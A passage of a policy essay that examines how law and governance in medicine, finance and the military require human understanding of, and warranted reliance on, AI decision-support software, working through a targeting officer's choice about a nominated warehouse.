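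Planted errors must resemble the mistakes that matter. Officers who learn to spot a crudely edited picture may still accept a seven-year-old label, so some planted errors should be plausible but outdated entries for real schools. The system must also remove every planted error before it can reach anyone who could order a strike. A separate team should design and run the tests, because commanders have little reason to look for their own unit's failures. The Pentagon office that oversees military AI is badly placed to run them because it had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

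Good results on planted cases don't guarantee good results on real ones. In 2015 American news media reported that undercover investigators had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had worked for years with threat images inserted into their X-rays. These failures show why an army should also judge each remedy by real nominations, though they don't show that the images were useless, because the investigators tested hand searches as well as X-rays. The army could introduce the remedy at some headquarters chosen at random, send investigators to check a random sample of what headquarters with and without it approved and rejected, and compare how many bad nominations got through and how many good ones were lost.

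## What laws, doctrine and proposed governance models require

The rules in force mostly set a result, such as verifying a target, and leave the method to whoever must achieve it. No treaty requires an army to plant errors in its own software or limit how many target nominations an officer sees in an hour. Doctors and banks have more detailed rules than military officers do, and one American statute comes close to requiring that doctors be able to form their own reasons.

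### The American test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, but in 2016 Congress exempted some decision support. As FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out, a program has to meet four conditions to escape regulation:

1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
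2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition is meant to give doctors independent reasons for their decisions, but the maker has the duty to design the software so that a doctor could do the review. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reviewing it does not violate this statute.

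FDA's advice on meeting the condition also draws on the other requirements. It advises the maker to describe in plain language how the software generally reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies, and to identify any patient groups for which its performance is untested or uneven. For each patient, the software should flag missing or unexpected data. FDA adds that doctors will understand a recommendation more easily if they can see how the software's logic applied to their patient.

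An opaque model could qualify, since FDA includes machine learning among the approaches a maker might describe. The maker would need a post-hoc explanation to show how the model's logic applied to a patient, but FDA's advice on this condition does not include a test of whether that explanation matches the model.

In FDA's view, software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review anything and automation bias grows under time pressure. FDA might not regulate a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted a heart attack within 24 hours. A sepsis alert therefore counts as a device. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

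A program that fails the test is still allowed if its maker meets the rules for medical devices. For a program like a sepsis alert, these generally include showing the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. American law thus lets makers either enable doctors to check the basis of each recommendation or have a regulator check the evidence for the program. The second option is a form of warranted reliance. By the same reasoning, eight minutes would be too short for the officer to review a nomination, so her software would need outside approval.

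The third condition has weaker support. The FDA reads it as favouring software that lists options over software that gives a single directive, but does not intend to enforce this when only one option is clinically appropriate. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a list of five diagnoses followed far more wrong advice than those who saw a single diagnosis.

The statute is binding and in force. FDA issued the guidance on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance only makes recommendations, and a maker may meet the statute in another way.

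### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first, listed in Annex III, includes software for credit scoring, recruitment, welfare decisions and emergency triage. The second consists of products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, and safety components of such products. It includes much medical software.

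Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the "deployer", the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and when it is likely to go wrong. Article 14 requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard an output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

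Together these articles require a modest understanding of the model and some help with interpreting its outputs. They don't generally require the overseer to have independent reasons. The nearest exception is the rule for software that identifies people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though both may be relying on the same unclear image.

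None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under the European Union's *Article 113* (2024), as amended, they will apply to the Annex III group from 2 December 2027 and to the product group from 2 August 2028.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, applies the duties to systems already in use by then only if someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A welfare office that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years before these duties applied.

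One duty already applies, but the same regulation weakened it. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. A hospital might comply by offering a short course. If the results of Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment also hold in hospitals, such a course could even do harm.

*Article 86* of the European Union's AI Act also gives rights to the people affected. If a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision seriously harms someone, that person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the deployer owes this explanation even when a person made the final decision. A bank employee might meet the duty by saying that the score counted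 heavily and that the applicant's existing debts were decisive. Müller thinks people are owed this kind of explanation, which covers the bank's decision but not how the software arrived at the score.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right today. The EU did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the article has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that makes the systems in Annex III high-risk does not apply until December 2027. The right also does not cover the product group, so most hospital patients will have no claim under it when a doctor acts on a sepsis alert.

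The officer's software is outside the Act altogether, because the Act exempts systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### A refused phone contract

Europeans already have a stronger right to an explanation under data protection law. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated credit check found she might not pay. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had assessed her. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in her case, C-203/22, that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

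The court held that neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. It suggested that a company might instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

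The ruling is binding across the EU and gives the affected person a right to have the company explain the output. Its main limit is that it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the same court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the requirement simply by having an employee approve whatever the score recommends.

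The court's suggested explanation is easy to abuse because a company can choose which change to mention. It could, for example, leave out that changing the applicant's sex would have changed the decision. The applicant could not detect this omission, but a regulator who could run the model with different data would.

### Precaution and the reasonable commander

The law of armed conflict, not data protection law, protects people near the warehouse from a strike, and it applies whether or not an army uses software. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but its basic duties bind them as customary law.

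People who plan or decide on an attack have to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they have to call off the attack. Many states define "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances.

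None of these duties explicitly requires an explanation. The duty to verify comes closest to requiring independent reasons, but it applies only where a check is feasible. If a drone can reach the warehouse in 20 minutes and nothing suggests that the weapons are about to move, the commander would find it hard to defend an immediate strike based only on a score. If cloud hides the site, no other source is available and someone is about to fire the rockets, the question becomes whether relying on the software was reasonable.

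Courts judge a commander's decision from his position at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, who had ordered his troops to lay waste to northern Norway because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They didn't, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the information he had. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a more demanding test to Stanislav Galić, a general at the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

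A commander who has never asked what a score of 0.87 means may honestly believe that the warehouse holds weapons. That belief might have satisfied the Nuremberg tribunal, but the later standard is that of a reasonably well-informed person, who would have found out how often such nominations were wrong. The later standard therefore implies that the commander's reliance must be warranted, and that the commander must understand the model well enough to know whether a score is a probability or only a ranking.

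Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks the law requires more than this. He reads the protocol's further duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, including the information that made the building a target. But commanders have always acted on reports from analysts and informants without being able to trace how each reached a conclusion. The law requires them to judge whether the source is good enough and to check its report if they can.

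His case is stronger on proportionality. Canada holds that commanders need an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what an attack will contribute, and Germany says military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. Software could estimate how many people are in the building, but the commander still needs his own reasons for thinking that these particular weapons are worth the expected harm.

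Boothby, also writing for the Lieber Institute, puts more of the burden on the state. Governments have to review new weapons before using them, and a commander may assume that a system issued to him is lawful when used within the limits the state has set. Boothby applies this to decision support as well as autonomous weapons.

That assumption covers whether the commander may use the software, but not whether this warehouse is a lawful target. It also depends on someone having done the review. Additional Protocol I requires a review of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but an army that classes its targeting software as an office tool might never review it.

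### Pentagon, British and UN texts

The best-known American policy on military AI, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, barely applies to the officer's software. Its January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The armed forces must test these weapons in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt, and train their operators, who must be able to understand the controls readily. In effect, the directive requires warranted reliance from the institution and some model understanding from the operator.

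The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon can include software that points out possible targets to an operator, as long as the operator selects them. The directive could therefore cover recognition software built into a missile launcher but not the same software used by an intelligence officer at a desk.

The Pentagon's general principles for AI, adopted in 2020, cover decision support. One principle, "traceable", calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and for methods and data to be auditable. The principles don't define "appropriate" or set a minimum level of accuracy. The department has since given speed more priority. In a January 2026 AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

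British policy is broader and covers AI across the Ministry of Defence. JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, published in November 2024, requires the relevant people to understand a system and its outputs to an appropriate degree, and designers to build in the means to do so. Systems must also be demonstrably reliable. Senior officials in each part of the department are responsible for compliance, and the riskiest projects are referred to the department's leadership or ministers. The directive binds the ministry's staff but doesn't give people bombed by mistake a right to sue.

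A British officer with the warehouse on her screen could therefore cite a rule that entitles her to understand the software, though "appropriate" is as vague in that rule as in the American principles. Neither country's policy requires her to have her own evidence for each nomination.

At the United Nations, states have negotiated over autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their draft, known as the rolling text, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Its 2025 versions cover weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, so they do not cover a system that nominates targets if a person has to approve each strike. A separate General Assembly resolution of December 2024 covers military AI in general but, like the draft, is not binding.

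| Rule | What it mainly requires | Who has to meet it | Legal force | Reaches the officer's software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US test for clinical software | A basis that the doctor can review, as the price of exemption | Maker | Statute in force, guidance not binding | No |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Model understanding, some output explanation | Maker and deployer | Binding, but applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
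| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of the decision to the affected person | Deployer | Binding, starting date disputable | No |
| C-203/22 | Output explanation to the affected person | Company | Binding now | No |
| Precaution and proportionality | Independent reasons where feasible, otherwise warranted reliance | Those who plan or decide on attacks | Binding now | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Warranted reliance, model understanding | US forces | Internal order | Only as part of a weapon |
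| JSP 936 | Model understanding, warranted reliance | UK Ministry of Defence | Internal order | Yes |
| UN rolling text | Human judgement and control | States | Draft | No |

Only the oldest rules in the table bind every army that uses decision support. They were written for human sources, and they let each army decide what evidence a reasonable commander should have about a program.

### A framework for commanders

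Several proposals would fill that gap. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) offers a simple framework for commanders who can't keep up with the technical details. The commander first considers the system's scope. A model that has learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston may fail in Germany, where towns look different. The commander next considers the data. Weather forecasters have vast numbers of past days to learn from, while a program that predicts uprisings has at most a few hundred past uprisings. The commander then considers how the operator will understand the output.

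On this last point, they suggest a change that an army could easily make. People who see a 90% chance of an uprising on a screen may treat the figure as a fact about the future. The screen could instead show that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. The officer would then read that investigators had found weapons in 93 of every 100 similar buildings, which might lead her to ask what "similar" meant.

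Probasco and colleagues make five recommendations, all of them about people and procedures:

1. Commanders decide when and where troops may use a system, much as they do with rules of engagement, and withdraw it when conditions change.
2. Operators qualify through classes and practice, with a demanding examination if the system supports lethal decisions.
3. Units go through frequent or continuous certification and keep records of how well the system works.
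4. Each unit has an AI safety officer, like the safety officers it may already have for weapons.
5. Units document incidents and harm, and publish some of the reports.

The five recommendations amount to requiring model understanding from the operator and warranted reliance from the unit. They don't require output explanation, and they warn that language models can make up justifications that fit what the user expects. They also don't require independent reasons for each decision, although they insist that AI can't replace human judgement. An army could adopt all five and still let a qualified officer forward the warehouse nomination with no reason beyond the score.

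The framework also leaves much to the commander, who wants targets and must decide whether the system that supplies them is fit for use. Probasco and colleagues themselves cite reports that Israel used its targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023 and far less afterwards. A commander who sets the criteria himself can relax them on the first day of a war, which would be harder if the unit needed permission from outside its chain of command.

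### The Red Cross and slower decisions

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the Geneva Conventions and monitors how armies follow them, focuses more on each decision. It holds that software may inform the judgements the law requires of people but must not replace them, and that users need enough time and information to question an output and compare it with other sources. It also calls for testing, training, and limits on the tasks and settings in which armies use such systems. These recommendations are not binding, but they are close to the strict view that an expert needs reasons of her own.

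Two of its advisers, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, argued in 2023 that commanders should sometimes use AI to gain time instead of speeding up, which they call "tactical patience". If software sorts the imagery in ten minutes instead of two hours, the staff could use the time saved to check what it found. The enemy may use that time to act first, so a commander who allows the extra checking has to believe it is worth the risk, as it nearly always is for a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.

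### Opening the system to inspectors

An eight-minute deadline is much less of a problem if someone else examines the software beforehand. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which lets an army's own personnel know how a system works, from external transparency, which informs other governments and the public. Armies are far more willing to provide internal transparency than external transparency.

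She also borrows a distinction from the US National Academies between "display transparency", which shows an operator in real time what the system is doing, and "explainability", which gives an account afterwards of why it did so. The officer needs display transparency to see during her shift that the signals feed has failed or that the imagery is a month old. The investigator, who has months, can use a detailed account of what produced the score.

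An army could take this division further by letting inspectors examine everything and showing officers only a list of conditions in which they may use the software. The evidence on explanations gives this idea some support. But inspectors can't know tonight that a bakery has rented the warehouse, and an officer who doesn't know that the software relies on lorries may not realise that the lease matters.

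Marijan, who does not propose such a trade, wants operators to understand the principles behind a system, recognise how its display may nudge them towards a conclusion and pass this knowledge on to their commanders. She wants the army to test and recertify any system that moves to a new setting, such as from Ukraine to a desert. She doubts that outsiders will be able to certify military AI soon, because armies keep it secret. Suppliers may offer to certify their own products, but she warns that they can manipulate the process.

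The regulation that postponed the AI Act's duties lets the EU's AI Office enter the premises of companies behind certain AI systems, copy their records and order them to explain how a system works. The Office can also appoint outside experts to help. A company that refuses may face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. No outside body has comparable powers over military targeting software. A parliament could give inspectors with security clearance similar access without publishing anything the enemy could use. Disputes over what the inspectors may disclose could be handled the way the court handled trade secrets in C-203/22.

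### Licensing users and systems

Inspection has little effect unless someone can act on the findings. Under a licensing scheme, nobody may use a system until a responsible body has approved it, and that body can later withdraw its approval.

Users can be licensed, as pilots are. The qualification that Probasco and colleagues recommend is a mild form of user licensing, and Wood's dedicated handlers would be a much stricter one. Licensing users guards against an officer mistaking a ranking for a probability, but not against a database that still lists a school as a naval facility, because a well-trained officer will see the same wrong label as an untrained one.

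A licence can also be given to the system itself, as FDA approval is, and the certifying institutions that Ross wants would issue such licences. Each licence would specify when reliance is warranted by naming the tasks, places and sensors for which testers had shown the system to be reliable. It would lapse when developers changed the model, unless the new version also passed the tests.

FDA is considering a version of this for medical devices that use generative AI (models that write text or produce images). The agency may judge them through a "competency-based approach", according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes FDA as saying that the way clinicians earn their credentials inspired the idea only "at a high level". FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled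 Medical Devices* states that the discussion paper is not guidance and changes no policy. FDA accepted comments until 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the agency had received hundreds.

The comparison with doctors is useful because, like a doctor, a program that can answer almost any medical question has no single error rate to approve. Medical boards test a doctor on a sample of tasks, supervise her early work and widen her responsibilities as she does well. But exams work for people partly because someone who can diagnose a hard case can usually be trusted with an easy one. AI systems fail in less familiar patterns, so examiners would need to include many more easy cases and some deliberate attempts to fool the system. A fault in a program also matters more than one in a doctor, because hundreds of hospitals may run the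 same program.

Another problem with military licensing is that the licensing body and the user may have the same superior. If the minister who wants more targets also appoints the licensers, the minister may press them to approve a system early. Inspectors who report to parliament would be harder to pressure, though a government at war might still overrule them.

### Two answers for the officer

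Suppose the army adopts system licensing. The next version of the officer's software has been right in 97% of nominations in her province, including those in towns and under cloud, which exceeds the 95% accuracy that the earlier calculation required for a strike. The licensing body has approved it for strikes there. The warehouse appears on her screen while cloud covers the site, and she has no other source. A drone could get below the cloud in three hours.

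The licence allows her to pass the nomination to the commander at once, because the software has proved reliable enough for this use. But under the Red Cross recommendations, she should hold it until the drone has flown, because she has nothing to check the software's output against.

The licence is less decisive than the 95% threshold makes it look, because the threshold shows only that a strike is better than doing nothing. The officer can also wait for the drone. Suppose that 97 of 100 such nominations are right, and that a mistaken strike is 19 times as bad as a correct one is good. Striking all 100 gives a net benefit of 97 − (3 × 19) = 40 correct strikes. Now suppose she waits, the drone exposes all three mistakes, and one store in five is empty by the time it arrives. The army then makes about 78 correct strikes and no mistaken ones. Waiting is nearly twice as good, and it remains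 better unless almost 60% of the stores would be empty.

The law of armed conflict probably leads to the same conclusion as the Red Cross's position here. A flight in three hours is a feasible way to verify the target unless the weapons are likely to move or be used before then, and a national licence can't release the commander from the duty to verify. If the rockets were already on their launchers, the licence would matter much more, because it would be the best evidence that relying on the software was reasonable.

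A strict licence can also forbid a use that the Red Cross recommendations would allow. Suppose snow has fallen, and the licence covers the software only when the ground is clear. The army must then switch the software off, so nobody looks at the warehouse that night. Under the Red Cross recommendations, the army could keep it running as a source of leads if it judged that use safe enough. The officer could then call an informant who was inside the building that afternoon and saw the rockets, and pass the nomination on with the informant's report and recent footage.

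Licensers could avoid this loss by approving the software separately for strikes and for leads. In the snow, she would then still have the lead but would not be permitted to rely on the score.
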